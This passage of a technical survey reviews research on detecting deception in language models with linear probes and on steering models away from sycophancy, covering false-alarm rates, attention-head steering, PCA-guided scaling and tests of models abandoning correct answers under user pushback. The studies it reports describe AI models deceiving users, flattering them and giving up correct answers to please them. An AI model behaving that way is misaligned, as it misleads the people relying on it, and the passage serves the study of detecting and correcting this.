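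A single linear probe may also miss information that the activations contain. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports AUROCs of only 0.61–0.80 for probes that used one dimension of the activations, while probes that used five or more recovered the signal. *Decoding Hidden Deception in Reasoning LLMs* trains a separate decoder, StateWitness, to answer questions about a model's activations in plain language. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 on seven deception datasets, 11.6% higher than the best text monitor (about 0.82) and 25.0% higher than the best probe (about 0.73). If the result holds on other models, FAR.AI's team would be right that internal access helps, even though the simple probes did worse than text monitors.

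Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. All four tended to work better on more capable models, but they measured this only on lies that a prompt had asked for.

### What a flag is worth when lies are rare

Even a probe that transfers well can produce mostly false alarms, and lowering the false positive rate from the 5% of the earlier example to 1% doesn't fully solve this. If 1% of 10,000 answers are deceptive and the true positive rate is again 90%, the probe flags 90 lies and 99 honest answers, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. In general,

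share of flags that are right = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of answers that are deceptive, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. Here the result is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%. If only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, the same probe would flag nine lies and about 100 honest answers, and only one flag in 12 would be right.

These error rates are also optimistic for a new kind of lie. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how many lies the probe catches at a false positive rate of 1%:

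| AUROC | True positive rate | Lies flagged, of 100 | Honest answers flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 90% | 90 | 99 |
| 0.945 | 47% | 47 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 8% | 8 | 99 |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, so the figures in the table are approximate. The probe in the example needs an AUROC of about 0.995, which Natarajan and colleagues' probes achieved when the training and test answers came from the same scenarios. At 0.75, the level in Cooney and colleagues' trained models, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong and the probe would miss most of the lies.

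The calculation also assumes that the false positive rate stays at 1%. A developer can set the threshold for that rate using ordinary honest answers, which are much easier to collect than lies, but honest answers in unusual situations may score higher and raise the rate. Mistakes in setting the threshold can hurt a probe's results even on familiar tests. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented an existing probe and corrected an apparent error in how its released code set the threshold, they got a true positive rate of 73.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. In the example, that probe would flag 73 lies and 99 honest answers.

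A probe with many false alarms can still save work, because a reviewer or a slower detector has to check 189 answers instead of 10,000. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 flagged lies and about one of the 99 flagged honest answers. Two probes built from similar instruction pairs would do much worse, since both might flag the same harmless fiction. A text judge is a better second detector because its mistakes are more likely to differ from the probe's.

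## Steering a model away from sycophancy

When a probe flags a sycophantic answer, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Steering acts before the model writes the answer, but it usually affects every answer, including those that would have been honest without it.

### The procedure

1. Obtain a direction, either from a difference of averages or from the weights of a probe.
2. Choose where to intervene, which is usually one layer in the middle or later part of the model, or a few attention heads.
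3. Choose the strength by trying several values on questions set aside for tuning.
4. Apply the change at each token while the model writes.
5. On new questions, measure how often the model is sycophantic, and check separately that it still answers correctly and writes fluently. Compare it with the unsteered model, with a prompt that asks for honesty, and with random vectors of the same size.

Suppose the direction for sycophancy is (2, 1) and the activation at some token is (2.5, 1.5). Subtracting half the direction gives

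(2.5, 1.5) − 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1.5, 1.0)

The score falls from 6.5 to 2 × 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.0, and the later layers continue from the new activation. The same subtraction moves an already honest activation from (1, 0) to (0, −0.5), lowering its score from 2 to −0.5. The new score may be outside the range that the later layers normally receive, which is one way steering can damage answers that needed no correction.

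Steering strengths are not comparable between models. Kelkar and colleagues multiplied vectors of length one by 2,000 for Gemma 2 27B but by only 200 for Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then drop it when the user objects. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and politely expressed doubt about each answer. They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect.

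To find steering directions, they trained logistic-regression probes on dialogues labelled sycophantic or non-sycophantic, depending on whether the model gave in. They trained separate probes for the residual stream, the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) and individual attention heads. They then ranked the heads by probe accuracy and searched for the best number of heads to steer and the best steering strength.

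| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, Gemma | Sycophancy rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads worked best, although residual-stream probes had reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma. Sycophantic replies often contain an apology, so a probe could score well by recognising the apology without finding what makes the model give in. On Llama, steering the heads along the probe direction lowered the sycophancy rate by 27 points, and steering them in a random direction lowered it by nine. About a third of the probe direction's effect could therefore come from disturbing the heads in any direction.

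The heads with the most accurate probes attended most to the user's objection and the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering makes the model rely less on both, but the steered model still often apologised. When asked whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, Gemma replied that the user was right to question it, then correctly repeated that the answer was humans.

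Steering the heads barely changed the accuracy of first answers, but it raised accuracy after the user's objection from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama. The rates imply that more than half of Gemma's gain came from questions it had first answered wrongly, so resistance to pressure explains only part of it. The prompt raised Llama's accuracy after the objection nearly as much, to 48.2%, and also made both models' first answers more accurate. Steered Gemma still gave some wrong answers. For example, when asked about the colour of Greek and Roman statues, it said that most had a whitish, natural appearance, although they were painted.

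The benefit was smaller on other question sets. With the heads and strengths chosen on TruthfulQA, Gemma's sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on the science questions in ARC. Llama's fell by five to seven points on each set, and the prompt did slightly better on MMLU.

Steering four of Llama's MLP layers instead of one did not help. It lowered the accuracy of the model's first answers from 51.8% to 41.5% and made some outputs repetitive or incoherent. Researchers also cannot count on finding a direction that works. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a negative result for the same kind of sycophancy, in which a model gives in when a user pushes back.

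### Steering for truthfulness

Steering for truthfulness predates most work on steering against sycophancy. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which trains probes to tell true answers from false ones, selects the attention heads whose probes do this most accurately, and shifts those heads' outputs in the direction associated with true answers while the model generates text. The method requires answers labelled true or false, but no examples of sycophancy.

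Genadi and colleagues tested a truthful direction of this kind on Gemma-3-4B. Steering with it made the model's first and second answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from dropping correct answers under pressure. When they steered with the sycophancy direction instead, the model dropped far fewer correct answers, but its accuracy changed little.

The truthfulness and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across heads. We would expect a negative value if truthfulness and sycophancy were partly opposites, but −0.22 is weak, so steering towards truthfulness moves the activation only slightly away from sycophancy. About a third of the 32 best heads were the same for both. A developer who wants a model to give more correct answers and also to keep them when challenged would probably have to steer for each separately, and Genadi and colleagues leave that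 combination to future work.

### Large reductions that may be guessing

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, report much larger reductions. They took 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added one or two fictional experts who endorsed a wrong option. Each question has three wrong options, giving 855 test items. They tried six prompt layouts on each of five models with eight billion parameters, for 30 configurations.

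The method first finds the model's sycophantic answers by comparing its answers with the answer key and the expert's claim. It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each token in the prompt pushed the model towards its answer, replaces the five most influential tokens with blank padding, and runs the model again. The steering vector v is the average difference between the original and blanked activations at the last token, over up to 50 sycophantic answers.

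The estimates are useful even without steering. In 29 of the 30 configurations, sycophantic answers depended more on the expert's text than resistant answers did. In four of the five models, the claim that an option was correct, as opposed to the expert's credentials, also accounted for a larger share of that influence in sycophantic answers than in resistant ones. Where the expert appeared in the prompt made a difference of up to ten percentage points.

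Steering lowered the sycophancy rate in all 30 configurations, by between 7 and 71 points. The rate fell from 96.1% to 25.1% for Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct with two experts, and from 76.5% to 24.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one.

But guessing among four options would also give a rate of about 25%. A model that always answered correctly would have a sycophancy rate of zero. A model that always chose the same letter would score close to 25%, and exactly 24.3% if that letter were correct for 77 of the 285 questions. The 24.3% rate appears in three configurations across two models. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this convergence as a shared state in which the models largely stop deferring to authority. They may be right, but they do not report how often the steered models answered correctly, so guessing is at least as good an explanation for the lowest rates.

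The way they apply the vector makes this more of a worry:

h′ = h + αv, rescaled to the original length of h

The formula adds v, with α set to 5 or 7. Subtracting v would seem the more natural way to reduce sycophancy, since v represents the effect of the most influential tokens, often those of the expert's claim. Adding so large a vector could also outweigh the differences between questions, leaving the model with nearly the same activation for every question.

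The researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate on 72 of the test items without checking accuracy, so the tuning could have selected a setting that broke the model. The rates on those 72 items were as low as 13.3%, which is better than guessing, but each was the best of 20 settings on a small sample. The experiment shows that steering can stop a model from following the expert, but it is much weaker evidence that a steered model goes back to the right answer.

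### Ready-made and purpose-built directions

Kelkar and colleagues compared ready-made role vectors with a purpose-built one, using random vectors as a control. They used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion, and showed the model each question with its two answers in both orders. The table gives the change in how often the model picked the user's answer.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B (59.7% unsteered) | Qwen 3 32B (84% unsteered) |
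|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −8.9 points | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −9.6 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −8.7 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −9.3 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | +3.0 | −1.6 |

The role vectors achieved 68% and 98% of the purpose-built effect on the margin, measured in log-probabilities, by which the model prefers the agreeing answer. That margin can shrink a lot without changing which answer the model prefers, as it did for Judge on Qwen. If we count answers instead, the three roles averaged about 103% of the purpose-built effect on Gemma and 62% on Qwen, so the ready-made vectors are a good substitute on Gemma but only a partial one on Qwen.

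Random vectors also reduced Qwen's margin, by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the roles. The effect varied widely across random vectors, so part of the improvement on Qwen may depend little on the direction. On Gemma, the random vectors had little effect on the margin.

The role vectors were nearly orthogonal to the purpose-built vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Different steering vectors can therefore produce similar changes in behaviour, and a direction that reduces sycophancy is not necessarily the model's own representation of sycophancy.

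There is little evidence on side effects. When steered towards Skeptic or Judge, Qwen gave the correct answer to all 16 factual claims in a test, but the researchers ran no standard tests of general ability. At a strength of 500, the Pacifist vector made Qwen keep repeating one phrase.

Even a steering vector built to reduce sycophancy may remove some kinds and leave others. For *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers to everyday questions, one principled and one sycophantic, and had people label the better one. They built a steering vector for Qwen2.5-7B from 45 of these pairs by averaging the difference in activations between each prompt with the correct choice added and the same prompt with the incorrect choice added. On 45 other pairs, steering raised the share of correct choices from 67% to about 76%.

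That is a fall from 15 errors to 11. Errors that favoured emotional reassurance fell from seven to two, but errors that favoured hedged agreement, which uses cautious wording to avoid disagreeing, rose from four to seven. With numbers this small, a change in three or four answers could reverse the pattern. The model also chooses between two finished answers, so the test does not measure how it would write its own.

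Pandey and colleagues also tested prompts that warned each of several models about its most common errors. Most of these warnings lowered accuracy. Gemma 2 27B fell from 93% correct to 61%, and only Mixtral 8×7B improved. Prompting can compete strongly with steering, as it did for Llama on TruthfulQA, but it can also make a model less accurate.

### Controlling the strength

Stronger steering does not reliably make a model more honest. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a vector built from survey questions whose answers do or do not match the user's stance. A strength of −10 reduced the model's preference for the matching answer by 58%. Doubling the strength reduced this preference further, but large negative values increasingly disrupted the model's fluency and made it contrarian in a brittle way.

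The same thing can happen on multiple-choice tests. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* reports how Gemma-2-9B responded to contrastive activation addition, the standard method of adding an average difference, on questions where the user states a wrong opinion:

| Strength | Honest answers | Sycophantic answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0% |
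| −80 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 0% |
| −180 | 29.0% | 51.0% | 20.0% |

Changing the steering setting from −80 to −180 hardly reduced sycophancy, but it made honest answers much rarer and left a fifth of the answers neither honest nor sycophantic. A developer who tracked only the sycophancy rate would have picked −180, the worse setting.

PCA-guided Activation Scaling tries to make control steadier by multiplying parts of the activation instead of adding a vector. It starts with 200 pairs of prompts made from ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers record which option the model picks when no user has given an opinion, and treat it as the honest answer. They then add a user who prefers another option, and reorder the options so that both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)". In one prompt, A is the user's choice, and in the other it is the model's original choice. Nobody has to judge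 whether a response is sycophantic, and the shared ending prevents the method from learning a difference between letters.

They find the 100 or 150 principal components along which the paired differences vary most, and split each activation into the part that lies within those components, p, and the rest, r:

h′ = μ + β²p + βr

Here μ is the average difference between the paired activations, and β is the only adjustable parameter. When β = 1, nothing changes. With μ = 0, p = (2, 0) and r = (0, 1), setting β to 1.5 turns (2, 1) into (4.5, 1.5), so the first entry becomes three times the second instead of twice. Setting β to 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), making the entries equal.

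It isn't obvious why multiplying by β should favour honesty. A β above 1 moves an activation further towards whichever side of each component it is already on, whether or not that side is the honest one. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the method by its observed effect. On the whole, β above 1 made their three models more honest and β below 1 made them more sycophantic.

They measured steadiness with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if honesty rises with every increase in the setting and around 0 if there is no consistent trend. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, their method averaged 0.92. Contrastive activation addition averaged −0.12, and the best alternative, putting worked examples in the prompt, averaged 0.46. Their method's largest reduction in sycophancy averaged 15.4 points, compared with 13.2 for contrastive activation addition and 13.4 for the worked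 examples, so the main gain is in predictability.

The predictability seems fragile. Using another layer reduced the correlation to 0.18, and using another number of components reduced it to 0.09. Changing the exponents produced correlations from −0.03 to 0.48. A developer can choose the layer and components automatically from the 200 pairs, but would still need labelled test questions to confirm that the steering works on a new model. The method also worked on written answers, raising Qwen's honesty rate from 58% to 87% on stories told by a narrator who was at fault. However, that test used only 30 stories, and excluding unclear replies could hide damage at high settings.

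A correct final answer does not establish that a steered model has kept its ability, because the model may have reached it through faulty reasoning. In one problem, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the chance of drawing three consecutive cards of one suit. It agreed with the user's wrong option when unsteered and chose the right one when steered at β = 1.2 and 1.5. At β = 1.8 it still chose the right option, but it had halved both the number of winning hands and the total number of hands, and the two mistakes cancelled out.

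### Graded examples

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses seven replies to each prompt, graded by sycophancy, instead of pairing a sycophantic answer with an honest one. The researchers asked the model for a neutral reply, then had it rewrite the reply three times to be more sycophantic each time, and three times to be less so.

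They passed the activations from Llama 3.1 8B through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation using a few of its 65,536 learned features. They kept only features whose average strength never fell from one grade to the next as the replies moved away from neutral. A feature that keeps rising is more likely to track sycophancy than one that appears at one grade and disappears at the next, which is probably incidental. To steer the model, they set the sycophantic features to zero or pushed against them in proportion to the gap between the opposite ends of the scale.

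Fifty steered replies were scored for emotional validation, indirectness and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. Setting features chosen from graded examples to zero gave an average of 0.33, compared with 0.43 for persona vectors and 0.45 to 0.47 for features chosen from ordinary pairs. This is only weak evidence for using graded examples, because 0.33 was the best of ten variants and the others ranged from 0.37 to 0.48. The better of two prompts also scored 0.33, so a developer who only wants to reduce sycophancy could use a prompt instead of steering.

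The features also seem to cover only part of sycophancy. Their total strength correlated at 0.75 with overt flattery, but at only about 0.03 with conforming to the user's beliefs or failing to correct a mistake. The rewrites probably explain this, since at the most sycophantic grade the model called users "Supreme Being" and described itself as bowing down, which requires no factual error.

Bohacek and colleagues did not test the steered model's general ability. In their example of successful steering, the model answered "C" to a question that had only options A and B.

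### Labels for building and for tuning

A steering vector can need labelled examples twice, once to find the direction and again to decide where and how hard to push.

| Method | Examples used for the direction | Examples used for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, Genadi and colleagues | Dialogues labelled by whether the model gave in | Validation dialogues to rank heads, and scored answers to choose how many to steer and how hard |
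| Influential tokens, Nguyen and colleagues | The model's own sycophantic answers, labelled by an answer key | 72 of the test items |
| Role vectors, Kelkar and colleagues | Answers labelled for how well the model played a role, not for sycophancy | Philosophy questions with the user-matching answer marked |
| Purpose-built vector, Pandey and colleagues | 45 pairs labelled by people | None reported; they used one layer and a strength of 3 |
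| *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* | 200 rearranged questions, labelled by how they were built | The same 200 pairs |
| Graded features, Bohacek and colleagues | Replies labelled by the grade the model was asked for | None for the layer, as only one had a public autoencoder |

None of these methods needed a sycophantic answer that a user or reviewer had caught in deployment. Nguyen and colleagues came closest because they built their vector from the model's real failures, but they provoked those failures themselves and identified them with an answer key.

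Apart from the role vectors' 16 claims, most of these tests include only users who are wrong or whose opinion has no correct answer, so a model could get a low sycophancy rate just by becoming disagreeable. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) therefore also checks whether steering reduces agreement with users who are right.

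## Checking whether steering removes sycophancy or all agreement

A model that contradicts everyone does well on a test in which every user is wrong, but it would also contradict a user who says that the Earth is round. To find out whether steering has made a model more honest or only more disagreeable, researchers need to try it on several kinds of conversation:

| What the user does | Example | What good steering should do |
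|---|---|---|
| States something false | "The Earth is flat" | Lower agreement |
| States something true | "The Earth is round" | Leave agreement alone |
| Takes one side on a matter of taste, while another user takes the other | Cats or dogs | Stop the model from agreeing with both |
| Challenges a wrong answer | "That's not right, the textbook gives 1912" | Leave the model willing to change its answer |

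These checks also need controls, and the usual random vectors of the same length can be too weak a comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes vectors meant to make a model carry out simple word tasks. In a Qwen model, three non-random comparison vectors had normalised effects of 0.61–0.67, larger than the intended vector's 0.54. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so a random control alone would have made the intended vector's effect look specific. In a Llama model, the intended vector scored 0.82 and none of the others exceeded 0.09.

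### Testing both sides of every topic

For *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Matthew Buchan wrote 25 pairs of opposite statements. Six pairs covered matters of taste, seven covered topics on which training might have given the model an opinion, six covered common misconceptions and six covered settled facts. In each conversation, the user asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to talk like a friend, stated one side and asked whether it agreed, yes or no. The model responded to each statement 20 times, with some randomness in its wording.

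Testing both sides of a topic changes which answers look sycophantic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it seems to prefer books. On seven topics, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. It agreed with every user who preferred cats and with 95% of those who preferred dogs.

Buchan then built a steering vector from the training topics by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. Adding twice this vector at layer 8 cut agreement on the seven sycophantic topics by 89%. It also cut agreement with the six correct facts by 20%, making the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. Agreement with the false versions of these facts was already close to zero and stayed there, so a test with only false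 statements would have missed this side effect.

The vector seems to reduce all agreement, but some kinds more than others. It doesn't affect only sycophancy, because agreement with true facts also fell. To check whether it pushes equally towards "no" everywhere, Buchan compares statements that started at similar levels. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89% from 93%, while agreement with correct facts fell by only 14% from 96%. (This comparison seems to leave out a fact about dinosaurs, which the model initially affirmed only 55% of the time.) With a random vector, tested on some of the statements, the difference between the two falls was 7 points instead of 75.

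Steering had the largest effect on the topics where the model agreed most consistently with both sides. The correlation was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of the correlation is probably arithmetic, because when a model already rejects one side, there is less agreement for steering to remove.

How much steering reduced agreement with correct facts also depended on the prompt. When Buchan dropped the request to talk like a friend, agreement on three sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering, and the model still affirmed three correct facts every time. Steering at half the earlier strength then lowered agreement with those facts to 70%, compared with 97% under the friendly prompt. With a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment, sycophantic agreement was only 2% before steering, and steering lowered agreement with the facts to 93%. These figures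 come from only about 30 answers for the facts and 60 for the sycophantic topics. Still, the result without the friendly prompt is a concern for a developer who plans to steer every conversation, because steering reduced agreement with correct facts when there was little sycophancy to remove.

### How one vector can affect two separate regions

Buchan also compared the activations behind the two kinds of agreement, using 149 from sycophantic answers and 54 from agreement with correct facts. Each group was represented by the subspace spanned by its top ten principal components, the directions along which its activations varied most. Grassmann similarity is 1 when two subspaces coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.15 between the two kinds of agreement, compared with an average of 0.32 between random splits of the same activations. Yet the steering vector lay about equally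 in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic one and 33% in the factual one.

Three entries per activation are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that sycophantic agreement appears in the first entry, as (4, 0, 0), and factual agreement in the second, as (0, 4, 0). These are at right angles, so a probe can easily tell them apart. Now add the steering vector (−1, −1, −1), which has a third of its squared length along each entry:

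(4, 0, 0) → (3, −1, −1)

(0, 4, 0) → (−1, 3, −1)

Both kinds of agreement have weakened by the same amount. The difference between the two activations is (4, −4, 0) before and after steering, so the probe works as well as before. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it cannot shift one group more than the other at that layer, however far apart they are. The vector (−1, 0, 0) would have weakened only sycophantic agreement, but subtracting all agreement from all disagreement does not generally produce that vector.

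This doesn't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much further. Buchan suggests that a small early change may grow more while the model writes a sycophantic answer than while it writes a factual one. Another suggestion is that a few attention heads separate the two kinds of agreement, and that the residual stream blurs them together. Steering individual heads could help decide between these explanations.

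A simpler explanation is that the model's log-odds of agreeing were already higher for the facts before steering, a difference that agreement rates near 100% can hide. If the log-odds are 3 for one statement and 8 for another, the model will agree 95% and 99.97% of the time, and 20 answers will barely distinguish them. Subtracting 5 from both leaves agreement at 12% and 95%. Steering that pushes equally towards "no" on both statements could therefore reduce agreement with one much more than with the other.

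The separate regions may also partly reflect subject matter, which weakens them as evidence. The sycophantic answers were mostly about subjects like pets, coffee and seasons, and the factual ones about vaccines, evolution, the moon landing and the like. Random splits can't rule this out because they mix the subjects.

Buchan treats the results as a case study of one model, one way of building a vector and one layer. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects. Buchan does not claim that steering always fails in this way, and more carefully chosen directions might not.

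### Corrections the model ought to accept

Buchan's test has no second turn, so it cannot show whether a steered model still corrects its mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a is the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model then drops, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, accuracy changes by

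Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

A steering vector that lowers k can still do no good if it also lowers c. In Qwen3-4B, Lee's vector reduced k from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced c from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Random vectors of the same length had no consistent effect on this model. In Qwen3-8B, random vectors moved k and c together, while Lee's vector had little effect. In OLMo-2 7B, Lee's vector did no better than a random one.

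One remedy is to steer the model towards keeping its first answer only when that answer is probably right, and optionally to steer it the other way when the answer is probably wrong. This would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points with perfect knowledge of which answers were right, but it gained at most 0.4 with the best available predictor. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in using probes to decide when to intervene in a model's reasoning. The probes detected commitment to a user's wrong view better than commitment to a correct answer, by 13.5 percentage points in one model but only 3.1–6.3 in the others. Where the gap is small, intervening aggressively could make a model abandon sound reasoning.

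Lee's steering tests on the Qwen models made them answer at once, which probably exaggerates the conflict. Without steering, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when its replies could have at most 96 tokens, and 43.2% when they could have 1,024. It dropped 8.4% and 13.6% of its right answers. For the longer replies, the formula gives

0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 ≈ 0.057

so the challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 points. With short replies, a probe trained only on which wrong answers the model would change also predicted which right answers it would drop, with an AUROC of 0.59–0.67. With long replies the figure was 0.41–0.49, no better than guessing. Giving in and self-correction therefore seem easier to separate when a model has room to reason, but nobody has shown that steering can do so there.

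It is also debatable whether a model should change its answer when a user offers only doubt. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, whether or not the new answer is right. They compared claims from a user with the same claims from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was correct.

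Prompts against sycophancy, and steering in the two open models tested, made models less willing to adopt claims from both the user and the more credible source. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 in four OpenAI and Anthropic models and 0.90 in the open ones. Differences between models followed the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the more credible source's claim 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A developer who measured only deference to users would have chosen Opus 5 without noticing that it also resisted good evidence.

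### The search for a capitulation direction

A steering vector for giving in under pushback presupposes that the model represents giving in along some direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, by Saad Aamir and Muhammad Awais Bin Adil, tests this in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B before any steering. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Ask trivia questions and keep those that the model answers correctly. Push back in four ways: bare doubt, claimed expertise, an emotional appeal, and a report that everyone else disagrees.
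2. Have a language-model judge record whether the model switches to a wrong answer, withdraws its answer without giving another, or keeps it. Leave withdrawn answers out of the search.
3. Record the residual-stream activation just before the second answer, at every layer.
4. For each question with both outcomes, subtract the average activation before a kept answer from the average before a switch. Average these differences over the questions. Comparing within a question prevents the direction from merely tracking which topics the model is unsure about.
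5. Build the direction without one question, score that question's conversations, and repeat for every question.
6. Shuffle the labels within each question and run everything again, 20 times. The real AUROC has to exceed the shuffled average by two standard deviations.
7. As a positive control, use the same procedure to distinguish prompts with pushback from prompts without it.

Aamir and Bin Adil also set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 in advance.

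| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the examples used to build the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On questions left out | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model passed, so the researchers did not try steering and did not need random steering vectors. Shuffled labels are a similar control, because they show how well the method scores when there is nothing to find. Qwen's narrow margin over its threshold may not mean much, because the 0.582 comes from the best layer, and Lee found that choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflated a similar probe's score by about 0.02.

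An early trial shows why these checks matter. It used 52 conversations from 13 questions, and the direction scored 0.814 on the examples used to compute it but 0.53 on questions left out. Each activation had 1,536 entries, so a difference of averages could separate almost any 52 examples, even with meaningless labels.

The positive control was an easy test because pushback changes the prompt's length and wording. It confirms that the procedure works, but not that it would find a subtle direction. Aamir and Bin Adil limit their conclusion to a single direction of useful strength, at this position, in models of this size. Testing larger models, attention heads or combinations of directions could give a different result.

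The behaviour itself also varied with the kind of pushback and the model. Qwen switched to a wrong answer after 49.7% of bare doubts and 37.7% of emotional appeals, while Llama switched after 37.8% of bare doubts and 52.4% of emotional appeals. Showing that steering helps against "Are you sure?" therefore doesn't show that it helps against an upset user.

### Agreement, praise and giving in

Buchan's vector treated all agreement alike. Vennemeyer and colleagues derived separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, using questions that the model reliably answered correctly when no user had given a view. For example, one user might believe that 18 − 12 is 5 and another that it is 6. Both users are discussing the same sum, so subject matter can't explain a difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement.

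In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, close to a right angle, though the two directions partly realigned later. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. In the early layers the model seemed to represent only whether it was agreeing, which may be part of why Buchan's vector, added at layer 8 of a different model, was so unselective.

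The steering results supported treating the behaviours as separate. Averaged over layers, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 points in Qwen3-30B and changed the other two by at most 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points but had a larger side effect of 7.9 points.

However, in most of these tests the steering made the model more sycophantic. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a wrong sum, so there was almost no sycophancy to reduce. The better test of steering as a remedy used harder questions from TruthfulQA, where it lowered sycophantic agreement from 49.8% to 45.3% of answers and genuine agreement from 6.2% to 6.0%. These are relative falls of about 9% and 3%, so the steering was selective but weak. Genuine agreement also had little room to fall.

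*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, divides giving in into two kinds. In one, the model drops a factual correction. In the other, it drops a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. The researchers fitted a probe to each kind and tested it on both:

| Probe fitted to | Gemma-3-12B, facts | Gemma-3-12B, opinions | Llama-3.1-8B, facts | Llama-3.1-8B, opinions |
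|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. However, they used the activation after the reply, and a classifier given only the reply's text scored 0.91–0.97 for Gemma and 0.84–0.88 for Llama. Much of what the probes detected could therefore have been phrases such as "You're absolutely right".

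Steering gives better evidence that the models differ. In Gemma, the vectors for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions each worked about as well on the other kind. In Llama, the vector for facts changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 19 points, compared with 59 for the vector built for opinions. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. But a high cosine similarity can be misleading. Lee found a similarity of 0.785 between the directions for giving in and self-correction, but shuffling the labels also gave similarities of 0.6–0.9.

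Using the two Llama vectors separately also worked better than using one vector made from all the examples. The lowest rate of giving in on opinions was 7% with separate vectors and 14% with the combined one. For facts, the rates were 9% and 11%. The user was wrong in every factual example in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether either approach preserves agreement with users who are right.

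Praise therefore seems to be separate from agreement in the models tested. Giving in on facts and giving in on opinions may share a direction in one model but not in another. A developer who wants to reduce all three behaviors needs to test each one.

### Why some steering results look better

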